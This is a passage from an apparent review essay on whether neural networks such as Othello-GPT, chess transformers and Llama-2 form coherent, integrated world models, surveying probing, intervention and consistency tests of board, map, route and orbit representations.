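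Accurate probes for 64 squares also do not show that the network represents a board rather than 64 separate facts. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for connections among the squares. The linear probes use 192 directions in the activations, one for each of three states on each square. Lee and colleagues trained a more structured probe that learns one vector per square and one per state, and combines them. It matched the linear probes' 99 percent accuracy with about 57 percent as many parameters. About 60 percent of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares that touch it on the board, and this pattern was much weaker in control probes trained without Othello-GPT's activations. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself stores the board in this form, but if it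 stored only unrelated facts, there would be little reason to expect neighbouring squares to have similar vectors.

### Chess and the skill of the players

The clearest Othello results came from random games, but Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used games played by people. He trained two networks to predict the text of 16 million chess games from the website Lichess, one character at a time. The larger network made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. Linear probes identified a square's contents, from 13 possibilities, with 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with about 75 percent for probes on an untrained network.

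For the intervention, Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the network's internal representation of the board. The edit raised the share of the larger network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from about 41 percent to 92 percent. In one example, it also made the network's other pawns less distinct in that representation.

Human games also depend on the players' skill, which the board doesn't show. A linear probe could tell whether a player's rating was below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent on an untrained network. Karvonen then subtracted the average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games and added the difference to the network's activations as it played. When games began with 20 random moves, this raised its win rate against the weakest setting of the chess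 program Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. The probe had classified the players in nearly all such openings as weak, so the network had probably been predicting the bad moves that weak players would make next.

He suggests that the network estimates the position and the players' skill in parallel, and that skill affects the choice of move in the final layers. If so, the network combines two quite different kinds of information to choose a move. This is a modest form of integration, though his experiments don't show that either estimate changes the other.

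### A board made from rules of thumb

In *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) traced part of how Othello-GPT works out the board and concluded that it probably adds up many narrow rules. One neuron, a single unit in a feed-forward network, becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The neuron does not apply this rule to the same pattern one row down. The rule can also be wrong, because the move to A4 may have captured discs only along another line, leaving row 4 unchanged. When that happens, the network usually still gets those squares right, but in later layers.

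Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules by fitting a short decision tree, a few nested yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activity. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. Replacing rule-like neurons with their trees left the network's predictions mostly intact, whereas switching the neurons off seriously damaged them. Switching off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a particular diagonal, harmed the network's prediction of that move more when the diagonal made it legal than when a different line did.

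But more than half of the neurons in that layer did not fit a short rule. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Maar, who found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board and do not follow local rules. "Bag of heuristics" may therefore describe much of the network but not all of it.

Mitchell compares Othello-GPT to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by combining many circles, and contrasts it with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. She points out that rules tied to particular squares would not carry over to a ten-by-ten board. This is a good reason to doubt that the network has an abstract grasp of Othello, and to be wary of the claim in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) that it has a hidden model of the rules as well as the board. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the network's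 representation of the board is coherent. The neurons all add to the same residual stream, so a mistaken rule is one contribution among many, and later layers use the total. Two rules can favor different owners for square D4 while the total still gives it a single owner. Metzinger's constraint applies to the resulting model and does not require the process that produces it to be simple.

The design of a transformer may also leave it little alternative to a bag of heuristics. Someone following a game in her head updates the last position after each move. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer would need as many layers as moves, up to 60, to do the same, and Othello-GPT has eight. It must therefore work out each position from the list of moves without first completing all the earlier ones. One reader of Lin and colleagues' post suggested that a bag of heuristics might be close to the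 best solution under this limit. A board rebuilt at every move is compatible with the momentary reading of the globality constraint.

Othello-GPT's representation of the board is less reliable late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves grows during the game, reaching 7.1 percent at move 58. Nanda and colleagues' probes also became less accurate towards the end. From about move 30, the network sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, possibly because most of the remaining empty squares are legal anyway and a shortcut is enough to find them. Yet editing the represented board still changed the network's late-game predictions as expected. So even this small network seems to combine a model of the board with shortcuts that bypass it. Vafa and colleagues also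 found that networks trained on championship games can treat the same position as two different ones when different sequences of moves lead to it.

### Two games in one network

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games, so a single model of the board covers its whole domain. It therefore cannot have the robot's problem of two floor plans that show the charging dock in different places.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games at once. One pair combined ordinary Othello with a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. Many sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. By the test of sameness across tasks, these networks represent the board in one format rather than a separate one for each game. A probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as the other game's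 own probe. In another experiment, the two games had identical rules, but one used scrambled names for the squares. The two sets of board representations still matched closely after a single rotation.

The models also handle conflict between the games systematically. While a sequence of moves fits both games, part of the network's fourth layer marks the squares that would have different owners under the two sets of rules, and the fifth layer passes on information about which game is being played. Chawla and colleagues intervened on this circuit and measured the probability the network gave to moves that are legal in only one game. Ordinary Othello's share of that probability rose from 48 percent to 68 percent when they intervened in one direction and fell to 1 percent when they intervened in the other.

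The network responded differently to a more distant variant, in which trapped discs disappear from the board. Random games of this variant almost never remain legal in ordinary Othello beyond about move 12. When a longer sequence was legal in both games, the network settled on ordinary Othello early, and its representation of the variant's board degraded. A probe could read that board with only 67 percent accuracy, compared with 99 percent for the ordinary one. Both responses pass the test of coherence, and settling on one board resembles seeing a Necker cube one way at a time.

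Chawla and colleagues' result is the best evidence from board games that training can lead a model to represent different sets of rules together. But the games shared a board, so a mostly shared representation was an efficient way to predict both. They also tested only pairs of games in equal proportions, with one small architecture. Their result doesn't show that training would connect board games with subjects as different as cooking or treaties.

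In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, both from scratch and after ordinary training on text. When trained on the full set of random games, every version predicted illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time, and the different models learned highly similar features. But when the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent, so their skill at predicting the next move did not fully extend to looking further ahead.

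Earlier training on text did not reliably help either. On the championship games it made five of the seven models worse, raising GPT-2's error rate from 5.6 to 13.6 percent. Yuan and Søgaard suggest that knowledge of language may interfere with learning the structure of the game. The models apparently made little use of any text about Othello in their earlier training, though the games were written in a vocabulary of 60 bare moves, which offered few ways to connect them to that text.

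## Do language models hold one map of space and time?

Unlike Othello-GPT, which learned from the moves of one game, an ordinary language model learns from text about nearly everything, including where places are. Researchers can check what it has learned about locations as exactly as they can check what Othello-GPT has learned about the board, because every city has a known latitude and longitude. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of models from Meta.

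### Reading a map from names

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" used the names of 39,585 places around the world, plus separate lists for the United States and New York City. Three more lists covered time: historical figures with the year they died; songs, films and books with their release dates; and New York Times headlines with their publication dates. The researchers ran each name or headline through the model by itself and saved the residual stream at its last token.

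A linear probe turns those several thousand numbers into a latitude and a longitude. If the activations are *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, the probe estimates latitude as *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ, and it estimates longitude the same way with a second set of weights. Gurnee and Tegmark penalised large weights to discourage memorisation and scored the probe on places left out of its training.

In the largest Llama-2 model, the probe's R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for the United States, and only 0.36 for New York City, where most of the places are obscure. (An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) On the three time lists, R² ranged from 0.75 to 0.89. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly better, so the coordinates were already in a form that a linear function could extract. Rewording the prompt, for example to ask for the latitude and longitude before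 giving the name, made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably lowered accuracy.

A latitude probe could still be combining two separate maps, one for cities and one for lakes, encoded in different directions. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark left one kind of place out of the probe's training and then tested the probe on it. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Chance would give 50 percent. On the world list, leaving out a kind of place raised this error only from 11 to 15 percent. The main exception was entertainment, where the error rose from 16 to 27 percent, although the probe still put the works in roughly the right order. So different kinds of place largely share one format, which is part of what sameness across tasks requires.

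Gurnee and Tegmark assembled their map of places from thousands of separate forward passes, each of which supplied one dot. The map is therefore evidence that the model's stored knowledge of places is orderly. But Metzinger's constraint concerns active content, and there is no reason to think that the rest of the map is active when a model processes the word "Lisbon."

### Geography from word counts

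The simplest objection is that text already contains a rough map. Writers mention neighbouring towns together and use the same words for the food, weather and government of places in the same region. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, found only limited geographic information in the models of the time and suggested that models could get it from such patterns. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how regular patterns in word co-occurrence can make coordinates and years readable by a linear probe. These patterns are spread so widely that the vectors for the months still formed a circle in calendar order after every count of two months occurring together in English Wikipedia was removed.

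Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the objection on the same places Gurnee and Tegmark used. He replaced the model's activations with static word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that summarise which other words a word tends to appear with. For names of several words, he averaged the vectors. He also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which, unlike word vectors, distinguish two places with the same name.

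| What the probe reads | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

Some of the clues in the word vectors have little to do with location itself. The vectors for eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", and the vectors for western places are closer to those for "ucla" and "purdue".

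The last column of the table matters because a probe can reach a high R² with very little geographic information. Barenholtz found that guessing the average position of each place's country would score about 0.96. Gurnee and Tegmark had foreseen that if a model has one feature for being in France and another for being in Peru, a probe can learn to attach the right latitude to each. The probe would then be supplying the map itself. When they left whole countries out of the probe's training data, its error rose from 7 to 16 percent. It tended to place a missing country in the right direction relative to the others but not at the right coordinates, which they call weak evidence that the model represents space itself. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every probe did worse than always guessing the average position.

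That last test may be too hard. A probe that has never seen the Americas must extrapolate across an ocean, and longitude jumps from 180 to −180 in the middle of the Pacific, so the probe could fail even if the model has a good internal map. Another of Barenholtz's results is more favourable to the model. He removed from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a linear function could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what remained. Its estimates still correlated with the true positions within countries, at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what static vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. The model therefore represents some geographic detail within countries that cannot be predicted linearly from his static vectors.

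The objection does show that a readable map isn't necessarily a learned one, in Li and colleagues' sense of "learned", but the model may still have a map. A language model learns only from text, so any map it has must come from patterns in text, and such a map could still guide its answers.

### Do the coordinates affect the answers?

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested this by editing the activations of GPT-Neo, a small model with 1.3 billion weights. They gave it prompts of the form "Paris is located in the country of" and adjusted the activations at the city's name so that a probe would read a different position. Accuracy fell to nearly zero when they moved the position away from the true one and rose by less than 0.2 percentage points when they moved it closer, perhaps because the model was already doing about as well as it could.

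Almost any damage can lower accuracy, so the most informative edit was one that gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as expected if the position matters. However, the change was too small to alter the top answer. The scores also came from a separate classifier that Chen and colleagues had trained on the model's last layer, not from the model's own next-word predictions. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) adds that Chen and colleagues evaluated only edits to the match with real-world space, which leaves no comparison with edits to some other structure.

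Gurnee and Tegmark got a clearer effect with time. In Llama-2-7B they found a single neuron whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing this neuron at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a work had appeared. They also found two neurons that tracked location. Switching off one hurt the model's predictions most in descriptions of climate, while switching off the other hurt them mostly where the next word was "Europe". So information about location affects predictions about other things, as integration requires. But the two neurons affected different sentences, and nobody showed that a single change of position would alter both kinds of prediction.

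### The layout of a described room

A model already has its map of the Earth when it starts reading a text, but it has to build the layout of an unfamiliar room from the description. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied this in a version of Llama-3.2 with 3 billion weights, in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They generated short descriptions, for example of a cup above a table with a book to the cup's left, using 61 objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind.

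Linear probes identified the relations almost perfectly. Tehenan and colleagues then tested whether the relations combine like directions in space, so that adding the vector for "above" to the vector for "right" gives the vector for "diagonally above and to the right". Within a three-dimensional subspace of the activations, the sum and the actual vector for such diagonals differed by an average of only 6 degrees. In the full set of activations they differed by 67 degrees, so the subspace accounts for a small part of what the model computes about these sentences.

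To intervene, they asked the model where the object was and added one of the six directions to its activations just before it answered. The answer matched the added direction in 446 of 600 trials (74 percent).

| Direction added | Matching answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

They suspect that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is spread over several tokens, but that doesn't explain why "behind" almost always failed. More fundamentally, the edit may have made the word "above" more likely without moving anything in a represented room. A better test would move the cup and then ask about the book to its left. If the model has an integrated layout, the book's position relative to the table should change too.

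In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of whole structures, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Their texts described room layouts, metro maps, family trees, orderings of variables and interactions between people. In their probe, the distance between two items stands for how closely they are related, and the direction between them for the type of relation. The probe's distances correlated with the true ones at about 0.8, and editing the activations along its directions shifted the model's answers. The probe did worse on larger structures, and adding two stops to a metro map cut its score for types of relation by more than half. It worked about equally well on room descriptions in several languages. But Diego-Simón and colleagues trained a separate probe for each subject, so their results don't show whether the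 model represents rooms and metro lines in the same space.

### Is it the same map each time?

The closest thing to a direct test comes from small networks. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) gave each of 5,075 real cities an arbitrary code, such as c_1234. The networks received no coordinates, only the codes and the answers to seven kinds of question about the cities' positions, including the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, and whether two lines between cities cross. Networks trained on a single kind of question arranged the cities very differently. Those trained on distance produced thread-like shapes, while those trained on compass directions produced scattered clusters. Training on more kinds of question made the arrangements more alike, even between networks that had no kind in common. In a network trained on all seven, a recognisable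 world map was visible without any probe.

Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, which he called Atlantis, and trained this network further on one kind of question about them. If the network learned about the new cities by placing them on its map, it should also have been able to answer the other six kinds. Training on angle questions improved its answers to all the other kinds, but training on distance questions helped only with distances. Adding distance questions to another kind gave worse results than training on the other kind alone, and probes trained on the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much. A network that had seen Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as anywhere else, so Atlantis was not inherently difficult to learn.

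A network can use one map for seven tasks and still fail to add a new city to it. This is a failure to integrate stored knowledge, so it counts against a persistent world-model more than a momentary one. Park did not test whether his networks could use a new city described only in a prompt. His networks were also tiny, and he does not claim that large language models learn the same way.

For large models the evidence is less direct. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three kinds of spatial problem in English, Chinese and Arabic: inferring where objects are from pairs of relations, turning to face a new direction, and following a series of moves. In a 7-billion-weight Qwen model working in English, the best linear probes reached an R² of 0.37 for relative positions and 0.40 for the position after the moves, but about zero for the direction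 faced. The spatial information was strongest in the middle layers and faded before the last ones. An and colleagues conclude that spatial representations are "fragmented across task families" and only weakly connected to the model's answers. However, they used a different variable and probe for each kind of problem. Their scores show that the model represents some spatial facts much better than others, but don't by themselves show that it has several maps.

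The evidence from navigation is also mixed. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) describes a model trained on the relative positions of nearby places and the shortest routes between them. The model formed a layout that closely matched the real geography and could relate pairs of places it had not seen together, but it performed poorly when a route was disturbed. It is unknown whether the model used this layout to give directions, and a network trained on routes through New York shows that a model can give good directions even with a poor internal map.

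A person with a single map can also use it in both directions, from a name to a position and from a position to what is there. To test the second direction, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, gave three recent models coordinates in Los Angeles and London, asked them to describe each location, and compared the answers with Airbnb hosts' descriptions. Before any extra training, two of the models scored lower than descriptions picked at random from other listings, and the third scored only slightly higher. Answers scored higher when their wording resembled the hosts', so the scores probably understate what the models know. Further training with coordinates written as text worked best for recalling descriptions of locations the models had seen, but training with a continuous encoding, in which nearby locations get similar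 vectors, generalized better to unseen areas.

Distance judgements raise a different problem, because an atlas is a poor guide to distances on a sphere. In the LessWrong post *there is a globe in your llm*, jacob_drori trained probes to read positions on a globe instead of latitude and longitude. One of a globe's three coordinates is cos(latitude) × cos(longitude), which is not a weighted sum of latitude and longitude. If linear probes can read both an atlas and a globe from the same activations, the activations must contain more than two map coordinates. A separate feature for each country would let probes recover a rough version of both. So neither probe shows what the model uses when someone asks how far Lima is from Lagos.

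A model could also have a separate map for each language, even if the maps have the same shape. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) distinguishes similar geometry, in which the distances between items match across two languages, from shared coordinates, in which a probe trained on one language also works on the other. In its experiments, more data made the geometry similar but did not produce shared coordinates without text that mixed the languages. To meet Metzinger's requirement that a model depict numerically one reality, a language model would need something closer to shared coordinates, or at least a reliable translation between the maps. Language models share some features across languages, but nobody seems to have trained a coordinate probe on English place names and tested it unchanged on Chinese ones.

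No one seems to have tested whether the directions that represent north and south on the Earth are related to those that represent the layout of a room. They need not be, since a person can know where a cup is without knowing which way is north. The most useful missing experiment is simpler. Researchers could change the model's representation of Tokyo's position once, then ask in both English and Japanese for Tokyo's distance from Sydney, the direction of a flight there from Honolulu, and its climate and time zone. If all the answers changed to match the new position, the model would have one map behind them. If only some did, it would have either several maps or facts about Tokyo that don't depend on a map.

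## Can a model predict well with an inconsistent map?

A probe can show that a network's activations encode positions without showing that the network treats them as parts of one map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests that ignore the activations and check whether a single map could explain which sequences the network accepts and rejects.

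The tests apply to worlds that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. It has a finite number of states and fixed rules about which moves are possible in each state and where each move leads. The state could be the position in a board game or the driver's location in a city.

### One street with four junctions

For example, suppose a two-way street runs from west to east through four junctions, A, B, C and D, and every trip starts at A. The route "east, east" leads to C, and so does "east, east, east, west", which continues to D and then turns back.

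| Junction | Possible next moves | "West, west" | "East, east" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | east | impossible | possible |
| B | east or west | impossible | possible |
| C | east or west | possible | impossible |
| D | west | possible | impossible |

Both routes end at C, so the network should allow the same continuations after each. A network that allows "west, west" after one route but not the other does not treat the routes as leading to the same place. B and C are different junctions, so the network should allow some continuations from one that it rejects from the other.

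Checking only the next move can miss an inconsistent map. A driver can go east or west from both B and C, so a network that confused them would still predict a possible next move every time. The difference appears only after two moves. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, guarantees that for any two states of an automaton without redundant states, some continuation is allowed from one but not the other, though that continuation may be long.

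Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Anyone who judged the program by its rate of legal moves would think it had nearly mastered the game, though it has no information about the board.

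They therefore score networks in three ways, each from 0 to 1. *Compression precision* uses pairs of routes to the same state. A pair scores 1 if the network allows the same continuations after both routes and 0 if the researchers find any difference. The other two scores use pairs of routes to different states, such as C and B. Some continuations, such as "west, west", separate the two states because they are possible from only one of them. *Distinction recall* is the share of the shortest such continuations that the network also allows after one route and rejects after the other. A network that treated B and C as one junction would have a recall of 0. *Distinction precision* is the share of the continuations allowed by the network after only one of the routes that really do separate the states.

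A network gives every move some probability, so the scores depend on the cutoff for counting a move as allowed. In the main tests, a continuation counted as allowed if the network gave each of its moves a probability above 1 percent.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained three transformers to predict the next compass direction in routes through Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 junctions. The first network learned from the shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The second learned from shortest paths calculated with random delays added to the streets to imitate traffic, and the third learned from random walks. On new trips, at least 96 percent of each network's routes were possible, and 97 percent of the first network's routes were the shortest available.

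| Training routes | Legal next move | Junction read by a linear probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A probe could read the current junction from all three networks. But the two trained on shortest paths rarely treated two routes to the same junction alike, and they often failed to distinguish different junctions. The random-walk network distinguished junctions almost perfectly, but it treated two routes to the same junction alike only half the time. A network can therefore encode its current position in a form that a probe can read accurately and still not use it consistently.

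To picture the inconsistency, Vafa and colleagues worked out what street map would make the random-walk network's routes possible. They kept each junction in its real place and used real streets wherever they could, adding an invented street only when a route included an impossible turn. The resulting map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Random mistakes don't explain this, because when the researchers put them into an equal share of correct routes, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one.

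However, the invented streets come from the reconstruction, and nobody found them in the network's activations. About a fifth of the routes used to build the map were impossible, because the researchers had picked origins and destinations in a way that differed from the training data. But maps built from more typical trips looked similar.

The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of a network's moves with other legal ones. When each move had a 1 percent chance of being replaced at random, the share of the shortest-path network's routes that were possible fell from 99 to 69 percent. With a 10 percent chance, it fell to 8 percent. For the random-walk network, 97 percent of routes were still possible when half of all moves were detours.

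The training data probably explains the difference. A shortest path never doubles back or circles a block, so a network trained only on such paths gets few examples of the moves a driver can make after a wrong turn. Othello-GPT showed the same pattern. It scored at least 0.98 on all three measures when trained on random games, but the version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression. With detours at 10 percent of moves, the random-game version completed 97 percent of its games legally and the championship version only 5 percent.

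The compression test compares separate runs of a network, so a failure shows that the network treats the same junction differently depending on how the driver got there. That counts against a persistent world-model. The detour test is more relevant to the momentary reading of the globality constraint, because a detour happens within one run. If the network had an integrated model of the trip, it would update its represented position after an unexpected turn and change its directions to match. The shortest-path network usually didn't do this.

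### Seating three people

Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models puzzles about seating three people in a row. Here the state is the set of arrangements the clues still allow. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "Bob is in seat 2 and Cara is in seat 3", so a model should accept the same further clues after either.

GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression precision was only 0.21. The 110-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 had the highest compression precision, at 0.53. No model's distinction recall exceeded 0.57.

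The compression scores may overstate the models' inconsistency. A model failed if its verdicts differed on any one of five further clues, so a few scattered mistakes could give it a low score. If a model judged each clue independently and was wrong 15 percent of the time, its verdicts would agree on a given clue with probability 1 − 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.745, and on all five with probability 0.745⁵, or about 23 percent. Such a model would be unreliable, but it could make these mistakes without having two different pictures of the seating.

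### How much does one mistake prove?

The taxi test is strict in the same way. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 continuations and failed the pair if a single move fell below the cutoff. Suppose the continuations average 50 moves, or 1,500 moves in all, and the network wrongly rejects one legal move in 2,000. If those errors are independent, the network will pass 47 percent of pairs (0.9995¹⁵⁰⁰).

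The random-walk network's score of 0.50 is therefore compatible with a mostly correct map that has scattered gaps. Two other results fit this reading. The network passed every time when the researchers looked only one move ahead. When they lowered the cutoff to 0.01 percent, its compression precision rose to 0.79 while both distinction scores stayed above 0.95. At a cutoff of one in a million, compression precision reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11, because the network then accepted too much. The networks trained on shortest paths did badly on distinction at every cutoff, so the strictness of the cutoff does not explain their failure.

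Some of the low scores might have another explanation. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) point out in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that a network trained on good play cannot distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. Likewise, a network trained on efficient routes may give a wasteful turn a low probability even if it represents the street correctly. But this doesn't explain why the network produced impossible routes after detours.

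Balogh and Jelasity avoid the cutoff by looking for illegal moves. They trained 24 small chess networks and matched them against an opponent that always plays the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The networks with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75 percent of the time in ordinary games, but the opponent provoked illegal moves from all 24 networks. It succeeded in 97 percent of games against a network trained on ten million random games. Against a network trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in about 38 percent of games that started from openings in the training data and 86 percent of games that started with 60 random moves. The network trained on human games had apparently looked more reliable because its own good moves kept the game in familiar positions. Random training data helped with taxi routes and Othello, but it was not enough to prevent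 illegal moves in chess.

An illegal move shows that there is a gap somewhere, but not how large it is. The chess experiments also found a stranger inconsistency, in which a network makes a move that is illegal on the board encoded in its own activations. Balogh and Jelasity used a linear probe to read the board from each network's last layer, and had another opponent choose moves to make that reading as inaccurate as possible. Against this opponent, networks trained on the largest datasets to predict the next move still made some illegal moves, and more than 80 percent of those were also illegal on the board that the probe read.

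This is a failure of coherence within a single game if the network was using that board, but it may be that the board could be read from the network without the network using it. Balogh and Jelasity favour the second explanation. Karvonen changed a chess network's moves by editing its represented board, but both results can be right, since a board in the last layer may come too late to affect the choice of move.

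### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict well with a model that is consistent but different from the one researchers have in mind. Kepler predicted the planets' orbits by treating them as ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

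Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. On systems it had not seen, its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then applied what they call an inductive bias probe, which involves training the network a little further on a few examples of a new task and studying how it fills in the rest, rather than examining its activations. Someone who knows Newton's law and the relevant masses can work out the force at every point of an orbit from very little data. When the network was given the true forces at 1 percent of the points in our solar system, it predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

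Next they trained the network on the strength of the force in about 9,000 systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They ran the search on five samples and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

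The experiment shows that no single simple law describes how the network extrapolates. Vafa and colleagues think the network relies on heuristics specific to each task. The experiment doesn't show that the network contains five laws of gravity, because the five samples all came from the predictions of one retrained network, and a program that searches for formulas will return one even if it is fitting mostly noise.

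They found something similar in Othello. When they retrained networks to output the whole board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one, like confusing B with C on the four-junction street. Still, their pretrained transformer learned to judge which colour held more squares with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for one that had never been trained on the game. Learning to predict moves had evidently given the pretrained transformer reusable information about the board.

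Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the orbit result to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates, adding noise to make them tolerate small errors. When a network received 100 earlier positions, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998). When it received only two, the probe could read the forces instead (an R² of about 0.999). The networks that represented the ellipse also made more accurate long-range predictions.

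So a network that fails the test for Newton's law may have Kepler's model rather than no model. The evidence comes from the new networks, not the original one. Liu and colleagues also didn't intervene on what their probes read. They kept the sun's mass the same in every system, which makes the force easier to learn because it then depends only on position.

Kepler's model could be enough to satisfy Metzinger's globality constraint, which requires a world-model to be integrated but not to contain the laws of physics. Most people live in a coherent world without being able to calculate the force on a planet. Likewise, a network might have an integrated model of an orbit and be unable to answer a question about forces. But if it used a second model only for that question, and that model was unconnected to the first, this would be a sign of a patchwork.

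### The same skull drawn in two ways

The output need not reveal which kind of organisation produced it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* demonstrates this with a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Each picture came from a small neural network that took the coordinates of a pixel and returned its colour. The researchers trained a second network, with the same architecture as the skull's, to reproduce the picture. They used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting the weights in small steps to reduce the error.

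The two networks draw identical-looking skulls in different ways. Left-right symmetry appears in an early layer of the bred network, and later layers build on it, while in the trained network it appears only in the final layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network might widen the mouth or make the skull wink, but in the trained network it produces a meaningless distortion. The researchers think the bred network's history explains the difference, since its ancestors produced symmetrical images long before any of them produced a skull.

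*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* proposes the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which holds that conventional training tends to split one concept among several separate mechanisms and to tangle together mechanisms that should be independent. In one example from the paper, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but answered ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. It did so in all three trials. GPT-4 gets both sums right, but it might have a single mechanism for addition or several good ones, and its answers alone cannot settle which. Better performance therefore does little to refute the hypothesis, which is also hard to confirm without looking inside a model.

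Even if the hypothesis is true, a language model's active content may still be coherent. The trained network draws a good skull, much as Othello-GPT can represent a single board using many narrow rules. Fracture matters more when something changes. If separate mechanisms draw the left and right halves, correcting one will not correct the other. The skull experiment shows this for changes to the weights, but it doesn't show whether new information in a text would also fail to spread.

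Gradient descent may not have to produce fractured networks. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a network to draw a butterfly alongside a smaller network that had to compress its activations, and penalised the first network when the compression failed. The drawing network's internal patterns followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely than those of a normally trained network. They also taught transformers to divide numbers modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. A typical transformer needed about 8,000 training steps to reach 99 percent accuracy on unseen problems with a version of the method, compared with 98,000 without it. More orderly activations seem to help a network find a general solution, at least in a small and very regular domain.

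### What about larger and newer models?

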